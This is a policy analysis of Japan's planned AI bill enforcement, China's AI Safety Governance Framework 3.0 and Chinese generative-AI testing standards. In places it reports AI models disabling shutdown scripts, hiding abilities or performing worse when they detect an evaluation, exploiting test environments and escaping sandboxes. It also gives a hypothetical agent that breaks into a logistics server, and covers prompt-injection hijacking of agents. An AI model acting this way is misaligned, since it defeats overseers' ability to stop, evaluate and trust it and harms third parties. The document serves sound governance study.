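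The working group calls this an indirect penalty. It rejected punishing companies directly for what they do, or fail to do, in developing and using AI. A provider whose safeguards fell short of the safety duty would immediately be breaking the law, but the state could punish it only after it failed to comply with a request.

The outline of 18 November was less consistent on this point. One passage attached penalties to ignoring a request for information or a recommendation, while a list elsewhere mentioned breaches of an order or of the reporting duty. If the final bill punishes only refusal of a specific demand, a company that discovers an incident and keeps quiet risks no penalty until officials learn of the incident from someone else and ask about it.

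The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) adds on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year for individuals. The official outline does not settle any of these points. It gives no amount for the fines and, according to Infobae, says the level should follow other Japanese digital laws. The drafters propose to examine whether officials need inspection powers and, if so, how to limit them and protect trade secrets.

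Japan's privacy law is a likely source of the press figures. A 2020 revision set the maximum penalty for disobeying an order of the privacy regulator at 100 million yen for a company and a year in prison for an individual. That law also used indirect penalties for most violations. A revision promulgated in July 2026 lets the regulator take the proceeds of certain serious violations without first issuing an order, as Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated* explains. The AI bill would therefore start with weaker enforcement than the Diet has just adopted for personal data.

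### The foreign comparators

The drafters compared their options with European and American law, and cited the EU's AI Act and California's law as evidence that other governments already place duties on developers. For incident reports, they mention California's usual 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

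| | American state laws | EU AI Act | Japanese outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Systemic risk presumed from 10²⁵ operations | No figure; training compute is a possible measure |
| Incident report | Normally 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Without undue delay | No deadline yet |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, in the working group's comparison | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No figure yet; Nikkei reported 100 million yen |
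| When a penalty is possible | After a breach of the law's duties | After a breach of the law's duties | After a company disobeys an order or refuses a demand for a report |

A 72-hour deadline would let officials warn other companies while an attack is still under way, but the developer might be able to report little more than that something had gone wrong. After 15 days it should know much more about the cause, but the warning might come too late. Japan could ask for a short early notice followed by a fuller report, as many cybersecurity rules do.

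The penalties differ much more than the deadlines. Even if Nikkei's figure is correct, Japan's maximum penalty would be lower than the American one and a small fraction of the European one.

### An incident under the proposed rules

Suppose an American company offers an AI agent with two million users in Japan. A user in Osaka asks the agent to speed up a delayed order. The agent breaks into a logistics company's server to change the delivery schedule, and the change disrupts medical supplies to hospitals across the region. The American company discovers this on a Monday.

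The company's lawyers first have to decide whether the law applies. Two million users would probably be enough, but the answer also depends on a capability threshold that does not yet exist. If the law applies, the company has to report the disruption. A 72-hour deadline would fall on Thursday, and a 15-day deadline on the Tuesday two weeks later.

Officials then demand the agent's activity logs and a description of its safeguards. J-AISI might carry out the technical investigation. The company could already face a penalty for refusing to answer.

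If the company does answer and the logs show that the agent could connect to outside systems without approval, officials recommend that the company make the agent get the user's approval first. The company may decline if it has a valid reason, such as having already blocked these connections altogether. If it has no such reason and does nothing, officials issue an order. The bill imposes no fine on a company that obeys the order, regardless of the damage to the hospitals.

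The logistics company and the hospitals would have to seek compensation under ordinary liability law, and it is unclear how that law applies to AI agents. A separate panel, also chaired by Shishido, began work on that question on 24 November.

### Objections and replies

Six companies gave evidence to the working group on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They disagreed about how much regulation Japan needs.

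Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before release. It wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and asked the government to align them with existing reports on cyber incidents. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, wanted officials to demand only necessary information and to protect trade secrets. Members of the working group said companies might hold back from useful projects if they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

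The working group accepted much of this. In its outline, it promises clear criteria, protection for secrets and no duplicate reporting. The panel's later version still includes the duty to report a concrete risk before damage occurs, which is valuable because an early warning may prevent the damage. The clarity of the criteria cannot yet be judged, because the drafters have left both thresholds open.

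Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models and said voluntary efforts were not enough. It proposed incident reports and a risk report every six months. The company must already comply with California's law, so similar duties in Japan would cost it less than they would cost a developer new to such rules.

The speed of the process is also a concern, since the panel presented its outline thirty days after the working group first met. In June, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, had objected that the government allowed less than a week for comments on the draft AI Basic Plan. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the guideline of December 2025. The government also plans a public consultation on the new bill, and the length of that consultation will show whether officials took the complaint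 seriously.

Acting alone could also hurt Japan, which had promised to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, because developers might release their products there later or not at all. The drafters reply that Japan would be joining the EU and several American states. They intend to harmonise Japan's rules with those already in place, but this is only partly possible because those rules differ from one another. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a 15-day deadline would add little work for a company that already complies in California, while lower thresholds or shorter deadlines would add more. Anthropic suggested that governments accept one another's model evaluations, and that Japan count a company's report under the Hiroshima process towards its legal duty to report.

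Japan's weak leverage over foreign companies is harder to overcome. SB Intuitions warned that Japanese companies would carry an unfair share of the burden if the law did not reach services run from other countries. The working group replied that the law should "naturally" apply to foreign services with enough use in Japan, but a statute alone would not make foreign companies comply. A fine of 100 million yen would mean little to a leading developer, and Japan would struggle to collect any fine from a company with no office or assets there. Officials may also have nobody to send an order to when a model is openly released, because anyone can download and run it, sometimes without knowing who made it.

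The bill could still have some effect on large foreign developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sent representatives to the working group's hearing, and each has customers in Japan that might hesitate to buy from a company that defied a government order. The effect would probably be weakest on developers that earn little in Japan and release their models for free.

### What Japan took, what it changed and who decided

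The drafters named the foreign statutes they compared, so their use of foreign law is better documented than in most Japanese AI texts. They borrowed the idea of placing duties only on providers of the most capable AI, the possible use of training compute as a threshold, and mandatory incident reports. They rejected direct fines. The working group's list for the Japanese statute omits a duty to publish a frontier safety framework, which is central to all three American laws.

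The plan combines foreign ideas with a Japanese method of enforcement. Officials would still begin with a request, as they do in administrative guidance, but a company could no longer refuse indefinitely without consequences. If the Diet passes the bill in this form, the law will adapt its foreign sources but serve the same purpose.

Kahn-Freund's theory helps to explain why the plan met little open resistance at home. The plan's likely targets are mostly foreign. Jiji Press reported that the drafters appeared to have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and *Seoul Economic Daily* also mentioned Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Japanese industry had a representative on the working group, and companies that build on other developers' models would probably avoid the heaviest duties. The plan also supports Haley's emphasis on institutions over culture, because the government sought stronger powers after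 some companies ignored its requests. This evidence would be stronger if the working group had said whether those companies were Japanese or foreign.

Cabinet Office staff wrote the first proposal, and the working group and the AI strategy panel developed it into the outline of 27 November. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who opened the first meeting, has defended the plan as a way for the government to obtain information in an emergency. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report by Vietnam's state radio, says that the government will now work out the details with the coalition parties. The government intends to submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027.

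## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's main official account of the dangers that Japan's bill addresses, but it has no legal force. It lists the risks of AI, pairs them with technical countermeasures and gives safety advice to developers, companies that deploy AI and users. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version each September since. The framework includes most of the severe risks that researchers discuss internationally, along with others that matter mainly to the Chinese state.

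### Who writes it and what force it has

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides work on the framework. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the text with companies, research institutes and two bodies close to the regulator, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), an opinion article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, counts 26 participating organisations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) names Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0, along with leading laboratories and universities.

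Companies can ignore the framework without breaking any law, but regulators can still use it. In an interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared version 3.0 to a ruler that officials can use to measure companies. He added that companies following it would earn more trust from users.

The framework's stronger influence is on technical standards, because the same committee, TC260, drafts both. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into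 binding standards much faster.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described how officials want to check compliance through companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio website 央广网. Regulators cannot yet verify everything the framework recommends. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre admitted that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

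### From a future danger to a flaw in today's models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated loss of human control as a distant prospect. It listed it last among the risks, under ethics, with the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It described a system that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans.

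Version 2.0 made the scenario more specific by adding that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The drafters also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. Sheehan and Singer found two practical proposals in the framework: humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should install circuit breakers or a single control for stopping a system in extreme situations.

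TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some of these dangers as present. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It says governments and developers should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

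In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese research group Concordia AI, which monitors 47 frontier models, had already named recursive self-improvement as one of four new safety challenges (HK01, *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路*, 2026). The idea may have reached the drafters this way, though no document confirms this.

The largest change concerns how models behave under test. Version 3.0 includes unexpected behaviour among the security flaws of models themselves, in the same list as factual errors and malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. A model pursuing a goal may obtain system permissions without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box describes three kinds of incident that the drafters take from unnamed industry reports:

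- After users told them to shut down, some models carried on with their tasks by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and attacked real systems outside.

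All three incidents weaken the usual evidence of safety. Evaluators assume that a model's behaviour in pre-release tests predicts its behaviour after release. If the model can distinguish the two settings, a good result may only show that it detected the test. The drafters therefore conclude that such behaviour challenges both the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a system.

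The first incident closely resembles an experiment that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, in which OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script. The third fits the intrusion at the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. In August a Chinese model, Kimi K3, also bypassed a sandbox, or isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

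"Loss of control" is an unreliable term for comparing Chinese and foreign texts. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The ordinary Chinese word, *shikong*, can mean either that a machine stops working as intended or that people lose power over it. In the English text of version 1.0, "loss of control" describes faults in applications such as self-driving cars, while the passage on AI that tries to seize power uses "uncontrollable". The term's frequency is therefore a poor measure of how much attention Chinese drafters pay to AI that escapes human control.

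### Weapons and open-weight models

In 2024, Version 1.0 of the framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and to trace how customers ultimately use their systems.

Version 2.0 added that extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while composing its answer. It repeated the main countermeasure, removing weapons data from training, but this does not stop a model from finding the same material later and explaining it. Developers would also need to test what the finished system can do. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks prominent in the American debate.

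Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Version 1.0 did not single them out, though it noted that a flaw in a base model could spread to anything built on it. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that criminals could more easily train malicious models, but its only countermeasure was to assess more carefully how flaws spread. Version 3.0 adds that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy already in circulation.

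Open-source AI is an awkward subject for China because most of its leading developers release open-weight models and the government has generally supported them. The AI Safety Governance Framework calls for better management of open-source AI but does not treat openness itself as the problem.

### Agents and the grading of risk

Agents had no category of their own in version 1.0. Version 2.0 discussed them enough for lawyers writing on Mondaq to define the term from it, together with an OECD paper. In version 3.0 they have a separate category with four groups of risks:

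- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has access to more than it needs.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands the user's intention, or someone diverts it to another goal.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with the software or data on which the agent relies.
- **Memory.** The agent stores false or confidential information and later acts on it or reveals it.

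A parallel category covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen sees this as a structural shift in governance because an agent's actions in software now have physical effects (excerpts in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, China Daily, 2026).

The appendix on agents is the longest of the three in version 3.0. According to OhmyNews, it says organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk operations, and when an agent is retired, staff must cancel its credentials and shut down any processes still running. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices would have its own account and no access to payroll, and it would need a manager's approval to make a large transfer.

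These controls limit the damage an agent can do even if nobody understands why it misbehaves, but they are less suited to the most capable models. An agent that can find unknown software flaws may obtain permissions nobody gave it, a problem the document itself describes in its box on model behaviour.

Version 1.0 called for graded risk management in general terms, and version 2.0 introduced a grading system based on three factors: how capable the AI is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and, according to OhmyNews, sorts risks into five levels. Ministries are supposed to adapt the grades to their own sectors.

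American and European thresholds are based mainly on training compute, so they would miss a modest model that runs a national power grid. China's approach could give that model a high grade. However, a very capable model that is still in its developer's laboratory might receive a low grade on two of the three factors because nobody outside uses it yet, even though it could escape from a test at that stage.

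### The framework and the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, groups eight risks by whether harm arises through malicious use, malfunctions or wider effects on society. TC260 groups its risks by whether they originate in the technology, its use or its effects on society and the environment. The table places TC260's entries beside the report's categories and gives the version number for any entry from an earlier version of the framework.

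| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and earlier versions |
|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Illegal information, including threats to ideological security; help with crime (1.0) |
| Influence and manipulation | Cognitive warfare; "information cocoons" that narrow what people see |
| Cyberattacks | Spread of attack skills, outdated defences and attacks that agents start themselves |
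| Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (1.0 and 2.0) |
| Reliability | False outputs, bias, weak performance in unfamiliar conditions, and failures of agents and robots |
| Loss of control | Divided between unexpected model behaviour, under technical flaws, and escape from human control, under effects on society |
| Effects on the labour market | Falling demand for traditional labour (2.0) |
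| Risks to human autonomy | Emotional dependence on robots; loss of independent learning and creative ability (2.0) |
| No separate risk category; open-weight models appear under risk management | Weaknesses of open and closed models |
| No equivalent category | Interruption of chip and software supplies by foreign export controls |

The wide overlap is weak evidence of copying, because developers published the most striking incidents and Chinese and foreign experts read the same reports. The two documents also have different purposes. Bengio and colleagues summarise scientific evidence for governments without recommending particular policies, whereas TC260 attaches countermeasures to the risks it lists and later turns some of them into standards. The Chinese list is also longer, with nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 by Sheehan and Singer's count.

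### Additions peculiar to China

**Foreign export controls.** Version 3.0 lists as one of the technology's inherent risks that "certain countries" may use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. Version 1.0 had an almost identical clause, though OhmyNews considers it the most notable one in the new text. A sudden loss of supplies could affect safety, for example by leaving a hospital with software that nobody can update, but the clause has more to do with industrial rivalry than with how AI behaves. In version 1.0, TC260 also told Chinese developers who supply models abroad to comply with export control requirements, so it did not object to export controls in principle.

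**Closed models.** The AI Safety Governance Framework criticises closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer. It says that the company alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. This criticism serves Chinese developers, whose main American rivals sell closed models, but it is partly correct. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Open weights also allow an attacker to remove the safeguards, and the framework lists this risk in the same paragraph as the problems with closed models.

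China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Version 1.0 of the framework called only for "open platforms" for international cooperation, while version 3.0 describes the organisation as authoritative and recommends that countries use it to align their rules and technical standards. China is outside the international network of AI testing institutes, so a body it helped to found would give it more influence over such standards.

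OhmyNews also reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These principles concern relations between states, so a developer cannot test a model against them.

### Real concern or a signal to foreigners

Sheehan and Singer consider the framework mainly a domestic document, and their best evidence is that it has led to Chinese standards. TC260 also released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. They nevertheless point out that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in speeches, and that its testing for frontier risks lags behind America's.

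Statements by senior officials suggest that the concern is real. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and version 3.0 uses almost the same words. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Wang's warning is especially relevant because the CAC can turn it into rules. In May the CAC and two other agencies had already listed "operational loss of control" as a risk in a policy on agents, and work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

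The framework is also useful in diplomacy. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and has issued the framework in Chinese and English. On 15 September 2026, the day after the release of version 3.0, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about warnings from American AI researchers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new version as part of China's response. The timing is weak evidence that the release had a diplomatic purpose, since TC260 had also released the earlier versions in September.

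Chinese state media were hostile to similar warnings from American companies. A China Daily editorial called the companies' appeals to slow down a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This is consistent with the framework, which presents AI as dangerous but governable and makes innovation the first priority. That position allows China to take loss of control seriously while rejecting a pause.

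The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns China's priorities. Sheehan and Singer find that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. Some of the first standards completed under the 2025 plan covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Just before version 3.0 appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six AI risks. He put threats to political security first, followed by cyberattacks and leaks of secrets. HK01's summary, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, does not mention AI escaping human control. However, his list partly reflects his ministry's work on espionage and subversion.

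Chinese officials appear genuinely concerned about AI agents and cyberattacks, since several agencies have acted on these risks outside the framework. There is less evidence that officials will act on the framework's passages about self-improvement and deceptive models. A binding standard that required developers to test whether a model hides its abilities or resists shutdown would be much stronger evidence than another version of the framework. If the standard for AI agents covers only permissions, records and illegal content, the sceptics will have the stronger argument.

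### What China took, what it changed and who decided

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the risks of weapons misuse, loss of control and deceptive models without naming a foreign standard as its source. It clearly resembles international texts, but the borrowing is poorly documented compared with Japan's reprint of the Hiroshima code. Where it does borrow, the Framework adapts the text by adding material on foreign export controls, ideological security and national sovereignty, and it serves as a plan for domestic standards.

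Merry's account of local translation fits the framework's treatment of loss of control. Chinese experts kept the central idea, that a system might escape its operators' control, and expressed it in the language of the country's leaders. Kahn-Freund's theory fits the framework's proposed checks on companies. Third parties may verify what companies do, but regulators do the final review, and China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. The framework's three versions also resemble the repeated rounds that Halliday and Carruthers describe, although there is no sign yet that the framework has changed an international text.

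The CAC had the most control over the framework. It guided the project, its support centre helped draft version 3.0, and it will enforce many of the standards that follow. Companies and universities contributed expertise, but the list of contributors does not show whose advice was adopted.

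## State testing and mandatory standards for AI in China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it and show officials the results. These tests mainly check whether the service produces forbidden content. International frontier safety texts, such as the Hiroshima code, also call for testing before release, but they focus on dangerous capabilities, like helping someone build a weapon.

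### The duty to assess and file

Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) covers public services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, however capable the model is.

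Article 17 does not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, supplied a method in February 2024 with a technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The procedure has four steps:

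1. The company assesses the service itself or hires an outside agency.
2. The assessors go through every provision on training data, the model and safety measures. They mark each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attach evidence.
3. If the company did the work itself, its legal representative signs the report, as do the managers responsible for the assessment and for legal review.
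4. The company submits the report with its filing. Officials review it and can put their own questions to the model.

Failing a provision does not automatically block a service. The company may show that a different measure has the same effect, or explain how it will meet the requirement later. The report can then conclude that the service "partially" meets the requirements, which leaves the CAC considerable discretion.

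The CAC influenced release dates even before the measures took effect. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, then released several major products after August.

### The national standard of 2025

The technical document became the basis of a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the government issued on 25 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research group Concordia AI, reports that the government issued two related standards on the same day as this one and that all three kept most of the core provisions of their drafts.

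The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists the same 31 risks as the 2024 document, in five groups:

- **Content that violates "core socialist values" (8 risks).** These include calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- **Discrimination (9 risks)**, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
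- **Commercial violations (5 risks)**, such as copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets.
- **Violations of other people's rights (7 risks)**, including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health.
- **Failures in sensitive services (2 risks).** In fields such as medical information and finance, content may be grossly inaccurate or too unreliable to help the user.

The main tests have numerical thresholds, which the drafters carried over from 2024 almost unchanged:

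| What assessors test | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 percent of all data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
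| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

Assessors check the model's answers once by hand and once with software such as keyword filters. Companies screen each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and discard the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

The company writes the questions itself and updates them at least once a month. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, and a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political.

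The national standard gives some of the numbers a weaker status than before. The 90 percent threshold is in its main text, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". In 2024, TC260 told providers to act against a user who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day, but providers may now choose the number themselves. New provisions cover models that run on a user's own device and require regular checks for back doors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

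The most important omission from the national standard is a 2024 passage on frontier AI, in which TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The passage also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons.

Removing the passage changed little in practice because it had never led to a test. TC260 had placed it among the general provisions, and the assessment covers only the later chapters, so no company had to report on it. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also noted that there were no concrete testing requirements for these risks. The drafters may have removed the passage because nobody could verify compliance with it or because they considered the risks remote, but there is no public explanation.

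### One test, worked through

If a company draws 1,000 questions from its bank and a reviewer reads the model's answers, the standard requires at least 900 answers to be free of all 31 risks.

A sample gives only an estimate of how the model behaves. If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 88 to 92 percent, so a model near the threshold can pass or fail by chance. A model with a true pass rate of 89 percent would pass about one time in six, and a model at 91 percent would fail about one time in eight.

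These figures assume that the bank is much larger than the sample. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample is half of it and the margin of error falls from about 1.9 points to 1.3. But the estimate is more precise only for the company's own questions. Real users may ask about other things or phrase their requests to get around the safeguards.

A single overall rate can also hide complete failure on one risk. The standard calls for at least 50 questions on separatism, for example. If the bank has 2,000 questions, about 25 of those 50 will appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 percent.

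The test would miss most of the capabilities that concern frontier safety researchers:

- To learn whether a model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw, testers have to give it a computer system to attack.
- To learn whether it can help with a biological weapon, they need specialists who can judge whether its advice would work.
- To learn whether it would copy itself or obtain permissions without authorisation, they have to let it act over many steps.
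- A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would simply get a good score.

A company could include a question about nerve agents under the category of "other content prohibited by laws". A refusal would show only that the model's safeguards worked against that wording. The model could still contain the knowledge needed to answer, which matters if someone later removes the safeguards from an open-weight copy.

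### Is it safety or content control?

One argument that these tests are mainly about political control is based on which services must file. The CAC requires filing when a service can influence public opinion, a criterion that Chinese regulators had already used for online services in 2018. This criterion does not depend on a model's capability, so even a less capable chatbot has to file if it has a large audience.

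The requirements are also stricter for political content than for most other risks. A company's list of blocked keywords must have at least 200 entries for each risk under "core socialist values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination. There is no minimum for commercial violations or breaches of personal rights. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.

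The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated these standards and their drafts. In its introduction to TC260's 2024 document, CSET noted that some items, such as the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history, are "specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet". It made a similar point about the Standardization Administration of China's draft *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, in which "safety" includes removing material that criticises Party rule or shows China "in an unflattering light".

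This argument is strong but does not apply to the whole standard. Most of the 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement, also concern regulators in democracies. Even the group of political risks includes terrorism and violence. Officials can put all these risks under one heading because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

Defenders of the system can reply that it could also be used to test for misuse and loss of control. China already has a list of risks, a regulator that can delay a release, and companies with staff who know how to prepare an assessment. TC260 could add a risk to its list of 31, such as help with biological weapons, without a new statute. The CAC has also used filing for purposes beyond political content. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued rules requiring security assessments and algorithm filings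 for companion chatbots, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that these rules ban virtual partners for children and require companies to intervene when a user is in danger, for example of suicide.

Data filtering would be easier to reuse for weapons risks than the 90 percent threshold. Companies already filter training data for forbidden political material and could use similar tools to filter out weapons research. The threshold would be useless for weapons because one correct answer may be all an attacker needs. Even a perfect score would give limited assurance. If a model refuses all 1,000 questions in a sample, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that it would answer fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar questions, so an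 attacker who asks thousands of times might still get an answer.

Loss of control would require a different kind of test, in which the model acts on a realistic computer system while evaluators watch for deception. The test would also have to come earlier, because a model may escape from its developer's test environment before anyone applies to release it, as happened in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The reply is therefore right about the CAC's authority but much less convincing about its current tests.

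CSET doubts that officials can strictly enforce even the existing requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard calls for companies to repeat the assessment after important updates but does not define "important".

### Signs of a shift

In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines on responding to emergencies involving AI. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines created procedures and assigned responsibilities but mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The procedures could still help in a frontier incident, because officials would know whom to contact.

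On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group for AI safety, WG9, to take over from a group that had also handled subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The four vice-chairs come from state bodies, including the national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined WG9, so it knows the group's work well but is not independent of it.

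Two weeks later, TC260 published priorities that were more practical than Zhou's speech. They included agents, the grading of AI applications by risk, data protection and chatbots with human-like personalities. None specifically addressed weapons or deceptive models. A state-backed institute had added such subjects to its own benchmark in February, but companies do not need that benchmark to file a service.

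Agents received the most attention because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. It can operate software on a user's behalf, and attackers can hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page. Several agencies warned about it. Xinhua reported that a national database recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities between 14 and 28 April.

TC260 responded with a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards. Most of the threats are immediate operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia interprets as some concern about loss of control.

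### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a joint policy on AI agents. According to Reuters, it identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final decision.

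These measures apply to an agent's actions, which the question-and-answer test for chatbots cannot assess. For example, an agent could delete a company's customer records without writing a forbidden sentence.

The policy is less strict than some reports suggested. An unofficial translation on a cybersecurity blog, *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), says the government will "support the development of mandatory standards" in healthcare, transport, media and public safety. Officials still have to write those standards. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* used firmer wording on standards, reporting that high-risk sectors such as healthcare would face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves.

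The three agencies also want companies to use far more AI agents. City News Service reported a target of 70 percent adoption across major industries by 2027 and a list of 19 approved uses. The timing also points to industrial policy. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the policy appeared just over two weeks after the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus.

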